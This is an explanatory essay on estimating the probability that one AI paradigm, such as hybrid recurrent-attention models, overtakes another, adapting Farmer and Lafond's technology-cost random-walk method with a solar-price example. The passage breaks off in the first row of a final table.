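# Forecasting which AI paradigm will outperform another: trend extrapolation and sudden algorithmic advances

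## What is an AI paradigm, and what would it mean for one to outperform another?

An AI paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic design or training method. Transformers, the neural networks behind most chatbots, are one paradigm, and the recurrent networks that came before them in machine translation are another. New paradigms have displaced old ones several times in the past fifteen years. Forecasters would like to estimate the probability of the next displacement, and so would developers, who have to choose a design before they pay for a large training run.

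An architecture is narrower than a paradigm. It is the kinds of layers a neural network has and how they connect. Two paradigms can have different architectures, or they can share one and differ in how developers train it. Past replacements of one paradigm by another include both cases.

In computer vision, programmers used to hand-write rules for detecting edges, corners and textures, and a simple classifier then sorted images by these features. Krizhevsky et al. (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead trained a network of 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned its own features from labelled photographs. Its error rates were considerably lower than the previous best.

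In the mid-2010s, the leading language systems were recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and relates all the tokens in a text to one another at once.

Until 2024, the most capable language models learned mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The architecture did not change, since o1 is also a transformer.

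### How the designs work

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the text so far, a list of numbers called the hidden state, and updates it with each new token. Early information fades from the summary as the text goes on. The LSTM slows this loss with gates, small learned switches that control what enters the memory and how long it stays there, but it must still compute its states in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the network needs the tenth state before it can compute the eleventh, so training time grows with the length of the text however many processors are available.

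A transformer compares tokens directly instead of keeping a running summary of them. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The comparisons within a layer don't depend on one another, so graphics processors (GPUs) can do them in parallel during training. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons and 10,000 tokens require a hundred million.

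Vaswani and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a single layer. With n tokens and d numbers per token, attention takes on the order of n²·d operations and recurrence on the order of n·d², so the ratio of attention's operations to recurrence's is n/d. With d = 512, as in their smaller model, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document. Attention therefore saved arithmetic on the sentences in 2017 translation tests. Designers of rival architectures have concentrated on long documents, where attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence.

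A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers then train it on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. The trained model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it uses a substantial part of its compute when people run it. Comparisons based only on training compute miss that part.

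### Compute, benchmarks and straight lines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The larger 2017 transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, which took about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a model with seven billion parameters trained on six trillion tokens takes about 2.5×10²³ FLOP. That is about eleven thousand times as much as the 2017 transformer, though such a model is modest by the standards of 2026.

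Performance is harder to measure. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and any one benchmark is informative only for a while. Very weak models all score near zero on it and very strong ones all score near 100%, so a curve of scores over time has the shape of an S. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by fitting many benchmarks at once. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

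score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they could place on one scale models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five work, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method squeezes all of a model's abilities into one number, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. Claude models, for instance, did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one.

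Why do charts of AI progress so often have a logarithmic axis? Partly because of the range. On an ordinary axis that had room for the seven-billion-parameter model, the 2017 transformer would sit indistinguishably close to zero. The other reason is that many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, and a logarithmic axis turns that into a straight line. If a quantity y grows by a fraction g every year, then

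y(t) = y(0)·(1 + g)ᵗ, and so log y(t) = log y(0) + t·log(1 + g).

The right-hand side is the equation of a line with slope log(1 + g). For example, if a quantity doubles every year, going 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, its base-2 logarithm goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Steps of equal size up a logarithmic axis therefore multiply the quantity by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of models that set a new record on release rose by about 0.55 units a year, in a nearly straight line. They also found that capability tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On their fitted formula, a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times longer. Linear growth in the capability score therefore corresponds to exponential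 growth in the time horizon, so calling progress "linear" or "exponential" means little without specifying the measure.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

Saying that one paradigm will outperform another can mean that it will do better when both get the same training compute, that it will achieve the best result regardless of how much its builders spend, or that most people will use it.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. It has three paradigms, A, B and C, and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

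| Paradigm | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Best score at any budget | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 85, at 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% |
| B | 70 | 70, at 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| C | 65 | 75, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 75% |

Paradigm B performs best for a given budget, but nobody has trained a large B model yet. Paradigm A holds the performance record because a rich company spent a hundred times more on it. Most customers use paradigm C because it is good enough, cheap to run and supported by existing software. The forecast "B will overtake A by 2028" is already true if we compare performance at equal budgets, but it may never be true if we compare records or adoption. The ranking at equal budgets can also change with the size of the budget, since a paradigm that leads at 10²⁴ FLOP may trail at 10²⁶.

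Some real comparisons give both paradigms the same budget. In the 2017 translation tests, the larger transformer and Google's recurrent system each took about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP to train for English to German, and the transformer scored higher. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison between Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter transformer, and a near-copy with three quarters of its attention layers replaced by a modern kind of recurrent layer. The new model matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens and so 49% fewer operations. The ranking still depended on the test. At the end of the main training phase, the new model led by 3.7 points in mathematics and trailed by 2.5 in programming. After a further phase of training, it was slightly ahead in both.

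Efficiency in training did not carry over to every later step. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post from the same project, immature software slowed the new model's text generation so much that it needed more compute than the old one for reinforcement learning. The developers of Mellum 2, a coding model meant to run inside programmers' editors, tried similar designs but rejected them. Every variant responded more slowly than a pure-attention model on short inputs, the inputs that mattered for the product, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Both teams attributed the slowness to software and expected it to shrink. Until it does, fewer people may choose the paradigm that trains more efficiently.

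The record is hard to assign to a paradigm for a different reason. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed two proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). Outsiders do not know in detail how those two are built. Interconnects guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three leading closed models of early 2026 used recurrent layers.

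Even when a model's design is public, it is hard to tell how much of the model's success comes from that design. Kimi reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure combines the effects of changes in architecture, training and data. Sebastian Raschka makes the general point in *hybrid attention* that nobody can attribute such a gain to the layer design alone without matched tests.

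### Jumps in level and changes in slope

A new paradigm can raise a trend line once, after which progress continues at the old rate (a jump in level), or it can make the line steeper from then on (a change in slope, also called a trend break). A jump that lands far ahead of the earlier trend is called a discontinuity. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

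Suppose performance starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 8 in year 3. In one scenario, a discovery that year immediately multiplies performance by four, and doubling then resumes. This is a discontinuity of two years, and performance stays two years ahead of the old trend. In a second scenario, there is no jump, but performance quadruples every year from year 3 onward. Both scenarios reach 128 in year 5. By year 8, the first has reached 1,024 and the second 8,192, and the gap keeps growing.

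An observer in year 5 who has only the latest score cannot tell these histories apart, although they imply very different forecasts. Telling them apart takes several measurements after the change, and can take many if the benchmarks are noisy. A jump helps a paradigm catch a rival only if it is at least as large as the rival's lead, or if the paradigm was already gaining. A steeper slope will eventually close any gap if it exceeds the rival's slope and lasts long enough.

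### When the winner is a mixture

Some of the strongest recent designs are hybrids of recurrent and attention models, the two sides of the old contest. They interleave recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary that takes little compute, with a smaller number of attention layers, which can access individual earlier tokens. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. Its model card lists 69 as Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent despite its name, and 24 as a form of ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers.

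The shift away from standard attention is recent. In mid-2023 the essayist Gwern surveyed dozens of proposed replacements and concluded that none had superseded it in more than a few niches. By November 2026 Raschka, in *Blog and Notes*, was describing a general move among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) from full attention to hybrid and sparse designs, although some developers had kept full attention.

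If a model built like Kimi K3 topped every benchmark in 2027, people could disagree about whether the transformer had been outperformed, because three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent but it still depends on attention. The history of the two designs doesn't settle the question either. Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, according to *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026), and the transformer's novelty was to do without the recurrence. Today's hybrids could be called transformers with some memory added, or recurrent networks with attention added back.

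The terms in use don't clearly separate the paradigms. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) calls the same layers "recurrent attention", so supporters of either paradigm could claim them. The label "hybrid" also covers models whose less compute-intensive layers are not recurrent. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) applies it to models in which most attention layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Anyone who makes a forecast, or bets on the transformer's future, therefore has to specify in advance which layers count and in what proportion, which of the three meanings of "outperform" applies, and on what date.

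### Two ways to forecast

Forecasters can estimate the outcome in two broad ways. One is to extrapolate trends. The forecaster measures how fast each paradigm has improved, extends both lines on a logarithmic scale, and uses the size of past forecast errors to calculate the overtaking probability, the chance that one paradigm is ahead of the other at a stated future date. This requires a record of past performance for both.

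The other approach allows for sudden advances. For example, no 2016 chart of translation quality included the transformer, which had not yet been published. To account for such advances, a forecaster adds to the extrapolation a yearly chance of an advance that neither trend line includes. The forecaster has to estimate that chance, how large the advance would be, and whether it would raise the trend line once or change its slope.

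## How can one calculate the chance that one technology will overtake another?

The calculation comes from research on manufacturing costs, where long records exist for goods such as transistors, solar panels and polyethylene. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in how fast and how erratically they improve. They tested that assumption on historical data and derived the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another at a chosen date. Low cost in their method corresponds to high performance in a comparison of AI paradigms.

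### Cost as a random walk

Take the cost of one unit of a technology in year t, correct it for inflation, and call its natural logarithm y(t). The model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, so it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock n(t) covers everything else that affected the cost that year, such as a shortage of materials or a price war. Shocks are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. For solar modules (the panels alone, without installation), Farmer and Lafond estimated μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15 from 34 years of prices ending in 2013. The price falls by about 10% in an average year, but a 22% fall or a 5% rise is only one standard deviation from that.

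Earlier researchers mostly fitted a straight line to log cost instead:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t).

The two equations look alike but differ in how long a shock lasts. In the regression, a shock lasts one year and then the cost returns to the line. In the random walk, the cost drifts on from wherever the shock left it, so shocks accumulate. Suppose we know the drift exactly and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. Under the regression, a forecast for twenty years ahead is as accurate as one for next year, typically within about 16%. Under the random walk, twenty years of shocks have a combined standard deviation of 0.15 × √20 = 0.67, which means a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction.

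The wider errors are also more realistic, because real forecasts get less accurate further into the future. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead, where the regression often has the wrong starting point. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had used the regression to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data ending in 2009. Costs had risen in the preceding years, so their forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to the earlier trend. Prices did soon fall, but a forecaster can't count on a quick return to the trend.

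### How the error grows

Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. In that average all the intermediate years cancel, which leaves

estimated μ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m.

The forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. It can go wrong because new shocks arrive and because the estimated drift is off. Each of the τ future shocks adds K² to the variance of the error, or τK² in total. The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, since it is an average of m changes. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

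variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from random future changes, which no amount of past data can reduce. The second comes from not knowing the trend's slope. It starts smaller but grows faster, and becomes the larger term once the forecast covers more years than the data. For a twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the uncertainty is about the slope. With 33 yearly changes, they are 20 and 12.

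The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility from the same few changes. Five changes that happen to lie close together make a technology look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by replacing the normal distribution with a fatter-tailed Student distribution that has m − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of changes. With five changes, a 95% interval has to extend 2.8 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 2.0, but with 33 the correction hardly matters.

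Finally, the model includes a tendency for shocks to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond wrote each year's shock as n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1), where v(t) is that year's new surprise and θ, the autocorrelation parameter, is the share of the previous year's that carries over. With θ = 0.63, a 10% upward surprise in costs one year is followed on average by another of about 6% the next. This may be partly because many of the yearly figures are averages over twelve months, which makes neighbouring years resemble each other even if the underlying prices move independently.

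With autocorrelation, the variance of the error becomes K² · A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m).

Setting θ to zero recovers the simpler formula. At θ = 0.63, the variance of a long-range forecast is nearly twice as large.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. More than half are chemicals and metals. The others include DNA sequencing, hard disks, wind turbines and Japanese beer. They excluded nuclear electricity because its cost had risen.

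They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five latest yearly changes, forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 hindcasts. Dividing each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the predicted growth of errors puts all the errors on one scale. If the model is right, the scaled errors for beer two years ahead and for transistors fifteen years ahead should follow the same Student distribution.

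A hindcast from 1970 shares most of its data with one from 1971, so ordinary significance tests would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, ran the same hindcasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked unusual. With θ = 0.63 they did not, since about one simulated dataset in five or six deviated from the predicted distribution by more than the real data did. A value of 0.25 failed the test, and θ = 0 failed badly, with predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

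Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the errors, so its good fit is partly built in. Still, a single value had to fit twenty different horizons at once, and there was no guarantee that any value would. Autocorrelation measured directly in the individual series averages only about 0.27, so the larger value may be making up for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a follow-up paper by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), says that one reason to include the autocorrelation term is to make the theoretical errors as large as the observed ones. That is acceptable for someone who only wants error bars of the right size, but it makes the fit weaker evidence that costs really behave this way.

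The sample has weaknesses too. Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving, but someone forecasting partway through a series could not have done this. Long series also count for more. By their counting rule, the 79-year record for US milk supplies about 1,270 of the hindcasts, a fifth of the total. They found that the results held up when they gave every technology equal weight, and when they dropped a random half of the technologies. At horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test that range.

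Two other results matter for comparing rivals. Errors shrank steadily as the window grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, as they should if drifts are fairly stable, so a forecaster should normally use the whole record. And faster technologies were also more erratic. The fitted relation is

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost),

and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. US milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, while transistors had −0.50 and 0.24, and DNA sequencing −0.84 and 0.83. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in exchange for faster progress, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Either way, a challenger that is closing a gap quickly is usually also the one whose future is harder to predict.

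### From two forecasts to one probability

Suppose solar modules (S) now cost more than a competitor (C), and we want the probability that they will be cheaper in τ years. Let Z be the log cost of C minus the log cost of S at that time. Solar has overtaken C if Z is positive.

Each future log cost has an approximately normal distribution, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is today's gap plus the difference in drifts multiplied by time, and its variance is the sum of the two variances:

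μ_Z = [y_C(t) − y_S(t)] + τ(μ_C − μ_S)

σ_Z² = (K_S² + K_C²) · A*/(1 + θ²).

The overtaking probability is the area of this bell curve to the right of zero,

Pr = ½[1 + erf(μ_Z / (√2 σ_Z))],

where erf is the error function, a standard way of writing areas under a normal curve. The whole expression is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below μ_Z/σ_Z. All that matters, then, is how many standard deviations the expected gap is from zero.

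Farmer and Lafond illustrated this with an invented rival that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and was not improving. The starting gap is log(1/3) = −1.10, and solar closes 0.10 of it each year. Let the rival's cost also be perfectly steady, so K_C = 0. For five years ahead, with m = 33, the steps are

- expected gap: μ_Z = −1.10 + 5 × 0.10 = −0.60
- error growth without autocorrelation: τ + τ²/m = 5 + 25/33 = 5.76
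- with autocorrelation: A* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 5.76 = 13.8, and 13.8/1.40 = 9.9
- standard deviation: σ_Z = 0.15 × √9.9 = 0.47
- ratio: −0.60/0.47 = −1.27, which corresponds to a probability of 10%.

The same steps give the other rows of this table. The last column shows the results for a rival whose cost is as volatile as solar's.

| Years ahead | μ_Z | A*/(1 + θ²) | σ_Z, steady rival | Probability, steady rival | Probability, volatile rival |
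|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 | 9.9 | 0.47 | 10% | 18% |
| 11 | 0.00 | 26.6 | 0.77 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 59.3 | 1.16 | 78% | 71% |

A chart with two straight lines would show solar overtaking in 2024, eleven years after the forecast starts. The calculation gives solar an even chance of being ahead in that year, a one-in-ten chance of already being ahead in 2018, and a better than one-in-five chance of still being behind in 2033. The even-odds date depends only on the gap and the drifts, not on volatility. Higher volatility makes solar more likely to be ahead at any earlier date and less likely to be ahead at any later one.

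The technical choices change the answer noticeably. Leaving out autocorrelation would lower the five-year probability from 10% to about 5% and raise the twenty-year probability from 78% to 86%. If the solar estimate were based on only five yearly changes instead of 33, the twenty-year probability would drop to about two thirds, even with the same estimated drift and volatility.

Farmer and Lafond conclude that their method can reliably forecast the probability that one technology will overtake another, but they tested only the size of forecast errors for one technology at a time. They did not use past pairs of technologies to check whether overtakings that the formula gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. The formula follows from what they tested only if the two technologies' costs also move independently, as it assumes.

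### Time or cumulative production?

The calculation so far extrapolates by the calendar. Researchers call this Moore's law, a generalisation of Gordon Moore's observation about transistors: costs fall by a constant percentage per year, whatever anyone does. The alternative is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If x is the total number of units ever made, then

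cost = B · x^(−w),

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Under Moore's law, a technology that is behind but improving faster will eventually overtake its rival. Under Wright's law, improvement depends on cumulative production, so the trailing technology has to sell in order to improve, and a rival that sells more may keep improving faster.

Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws, along with four other formulas, in hindcasts for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, though the gap was slightly larger at long horizons. The differences between formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast badly, because with such short records an extra parameter mostly fits noise. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

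Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production are similar because production tends to grow exponentially. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a steady rate g and cost falls at a steady rate, then cost falls as a power of cumulative production, with an exponent w equal to the rate of cost decline divided by g. The data support this. In the longer solar record that Lafond and colleagues used, log cost fell by 0.121 a year and log cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, the same exponent they estimated directly from cost and production. At that exponent, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23%.

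Lafond and colleagues also worked out the error formula for Wright's law. If X is the yearly change in log cumulative production, the variance of the error is proportional to

τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²).

When X is the same every year, the second term becomes τ²/m and the formula is identical to the one for Moore's law. Wright's law has an advantage if experience grew unevenly in the past, because uneven growth lets a forecaster estimate more precisely how cost responds to experience. Such unevenness is rare, because cumulative totals smooth out fluctuations in yearly output. In hindcasts for 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

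For a business-as-usual forecast, then, extrapolating over time with Moore's law is accurate enough and easier. The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters when production departs from its trend, for example because a government subsidises one technology or buyers abandon another. Wright's law then implies that the rate of improvement will change, while Moore's law implies that it won't. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which is right. Using Wright's law to plan a subsidy also assumes that increasing production lowers costs, but the causation can run the other way, since lower prices attract buyers and so increase production.

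### What happened to solar prices after 2013

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices that we can now check. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, their formula gives a median of about $0.25 for 2025, with a 95% interval from roughly $0.05 to $1.27, in 2013 dollars. The price at the end of 2025 was about $0.09, according to an industry roadmap reported by Human Progress. Under the formula, a price that low or lower had about an 11% chance. If we adjust for general inflation of about a third since 2013, the chance falls to about 6%.

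Solar prices had fallen by about 17% a year before correcting for inflation, compared with the forecast of 10%. The hypothetical rival would have stayed at about $0.27. Over twelve years, solar went from three times the rival's price to a third of it. The formula gave a 55% chance that solar would be cheaper by the end of that period.

The outcome is well inside the 95% interval, but one observation can't show that the interval was the right width. The two prices also aren't strictly comparable, because Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources to cover the years since 1975, and its figures from 2010 on are for modules sold in Europe.

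Part of the fall also reflects a glut. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) puts module factories' capacity at the end of 2025 at 1,635 gigawatts a year, though many of the lines were old, and estimates that year's output of solar cells at 878 gigawatts. Manufacturers with so much spare capacity may sell at a loss, and a price below cost is weak evidence of technological progress. International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* show prices falling sharply between 2022 and 2025, then changing little up to early 2026.

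Wright's law would not have done much better. Jäger-Waldau reports that solar production grew by 29.6% a year from 2014 to 2025, or about 0.26 in logarithms. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, then with the exponent of 0.38, log cost would fall by about 0.10 a year, nearly the same as in Farmer and Lafond's forecast.

Most professional forecasts from the previous decade were further off in the same direction. A review of almost 3,000 of them, described in pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), found that they predicted an average fall in PV costs of 2.6% a year for 2010 to 2020, and that even the boldest predicted only 6%. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. They recommend using expert judgement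 and extrapolation together, though extrapolation has the advantage that its past errors are on record.

A forecaster who added the twelve new years to the record would estimate a steeper drift, about −0.12. But in IRENA's annual survey, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) describe the cost of solar power as stabilising and expect slower declines up to 2035. If they are right, the updated extrapolation will be too optimistic, after the earlier one was too cautious.

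### What the formula leaves out

Independence is the easiest assumption to question, because the costs of two energy technologies may both rise when steel or borrowing becomes more expensive, and both fall after the same advance in manufacturing. A shock that hits both equally does not change the gap between them. The exact variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, but the formula omits the covariance term. If the two costs tend to move together, σ_Z is too large and the calculated probability is too close to 50%. If one technology gains when the other loses, as when they compete for the same engineers or investors, σ_Z is too small and the probability is too far from 50%.

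A comparable unit is often harder to find than the formula suggests. Electricity is a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour is the same product whatever generates it. Even so, coal plants became cleaner and nuclear plants safer, and the cost of those improvements looks like lack of progress in the data. Televisions improved so much that "one television" is hardly the same product from one decade to another. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for quality, but excluding every questionable series would have left them with almost no data. They also avoided naming a real competitor for solar modules. A buyer of electricity also pays for installation, financing and storage, whose costs had fallen more slowly than the price of modules.

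A cost advantage does not guarantee adoption, which later work by the same Oxford group treats separately. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveys the group's decade of research on performance curves, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) develops probabilistic forecasts of use from 120 historical growth records. Use follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and Wagenvoort found that standard methods of fitting the curve tend to put that ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth has happened. His 90% interval for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold range.

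The method's most important weakness for forecasting sudden advances is how it handles trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies contain several clear breaks, and their test counts the resulting forecast errors. Their error bars therefore allow for breaks about as frequent and as large as those technologies had on average. But the model has no separate term for a break and treats a breakthrough as one more shock from a bell curve. If a technology is more prone to jumps than polystyrene or aluminium, its error bars will be too narrow unless the forecaster adds jumps explicitly.

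In practice, the track record must also include at least five years of data, which give four yearly changes. With only three changes, the Student distribution has an infinite variance.

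## Does the calculation carry over to rival AI paradigms?

The same formula will return a probability if a forecaster replaces the price of solar modules with a measure of AI performance, but the inputs are harder to obtain. The calculation needs one measure that is valid for both paradigms, a record of several years for each, a drift and a volatility estimated from each record, and the correlation between the two paradigms' shocks. Solar modules had an obvious measure, dollars per watt, and a 34-year record. Rival AI paradigms have no obvious common measure and no record of comparable length.

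### A scale with equal steps

Forecasting whether one paradigm will overtake another requires measuring the gap between them and projecting how fast it is closing, while a ranking is enough to decide which is ahead today.

Whether a challenger is forecast to catch up can depend on the scale used to measure progress. In a hypothetical case, an incumbent rises from 90% to 97% on a benchmark in one year, while a challenger rises from 50% to 62%. The gap shrinks from 40 to 35 percentage points, so at that rate the challenger catches up in seven more years. But the incumbent has cut its errors by more than two thirds, and the challenger by only about a quarter. On a log-odds scale, the kind Ho and colleagues use to turn scores into capabilities, the gap grows from 2.2 to 3.0, so if the trend continues the challenger never catches up.

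The forecaster therefore needs an interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has one for AI. He compares general capability to skill at football. Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but no natural unit measures either gap. Sprint times have a unit, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. AI measures share this weakness to different degrees.

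Benchmark percentages are the worst of these measures. They have a floor and a ceiling, and there is no reason to think that the step from 10% to 20% is as large as the step from 80% to 90%.

Elo ratings, the chess system that some chatbot leaderboards borrow, do have equal steps in one sense, because a 100-point lead always means winning about 64% of contests, whether the players are weak or strong. But the ratings measure how often one player beats another, which Lewis points out can differ a lot from how much better that player is. The best chess engines never lose to humans, largely because they never make a clear mistake, but few people would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. Elo is therefore useful for little beyond forecasting which paradigm's chatbots people will prefer.

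The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, and this assumption determines how it measures progress. On a benchmark of standard slope, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. A straight line clipped at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters less than who writes the benchmarks. Since 2024 most new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and by his estimate they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones did. This could exaggerate the progress of reasoning models, which are strongest in those areas. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, but the possible bias should concern anyone using the index to compare reasoning models with another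 paradigm.

Time horizon has a true zero and a real unit, the minute, but measuring progress in plain minutes gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every extra minute were an equal step, that single upgrade would be a larger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this by treating each doubling as an equal step. On METR's tasks, each doubling corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks completed. The formula already uses logarithms, so log time horizon is a usable measure for a forecast about software tasks, though Lewis doubts that it measures anything broader.

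The closest equivalent to the price of a solar module is the training compute a paradigm needs to reach a fixed result, such as a given score on a given test. Operations can be counted, so it is meaningful to say that one paradigm needs half as many as another. Lewis accepts compute as a proper scale for efficiency but adds that a model isn't ten times more capable because it needs a tenth of the compute. That objection matters little here because the forecast can be about compute itself, such as whether paradigm B will need fewer operations than paradigm A to reach that score by 2030.

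The calculation compares paradigms only at equal budgets and around one performance target. The ranking may differ at a harder target, since some improvements save more compute at larger scales. The calculation also ignores the compute that reasoning models use when people run them. It requires both paradigms to have reached the target already, and once models far exceed that target, developers stop training models that only just reach it, so there is no new data.

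### An invented contest

This example applies the calculation to two imaginary paradigms, comparing the training compute each needs for a fixed result. The incumbent's requirement falls 3-fold a year, with a volatility of 0.5. The challenger needs 10 times as much compute today, but its requirement falls 6-fold a year, with a volatility of 1.0. Each has a record of five yearly changes (m = 5), the shocks are independent, and there is no autocorrelation (θ = 0). These rates are plausible, since Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about 6-fold a year across the field.

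The steps are the same as in the solar example, with a gap in logarithms that is positive when the challenger is ahead:

- starting gap: −log 10 = −2.30
- yearly change in the gap: log 6 − log 3 = log 2 = 0.69
- median crossing: 2.30/0.69 = 3.3 years from now
- variance after τ years: (0.5² + 1.0²)(τ + τ²/5).

For five years ahead, the expected gap is −2.30 + 5 × 0.69 = 1.16 and the variance is 1.25 × 10 = 12.5, which makes the standard deviation 3.54. The expected gap is a third of a standard deviation above zero, so the challenger has a 63% chance of being ahead. The first row of the table gives the results for two, five and ten years, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

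| Assumption | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31% | 63% | 78% |
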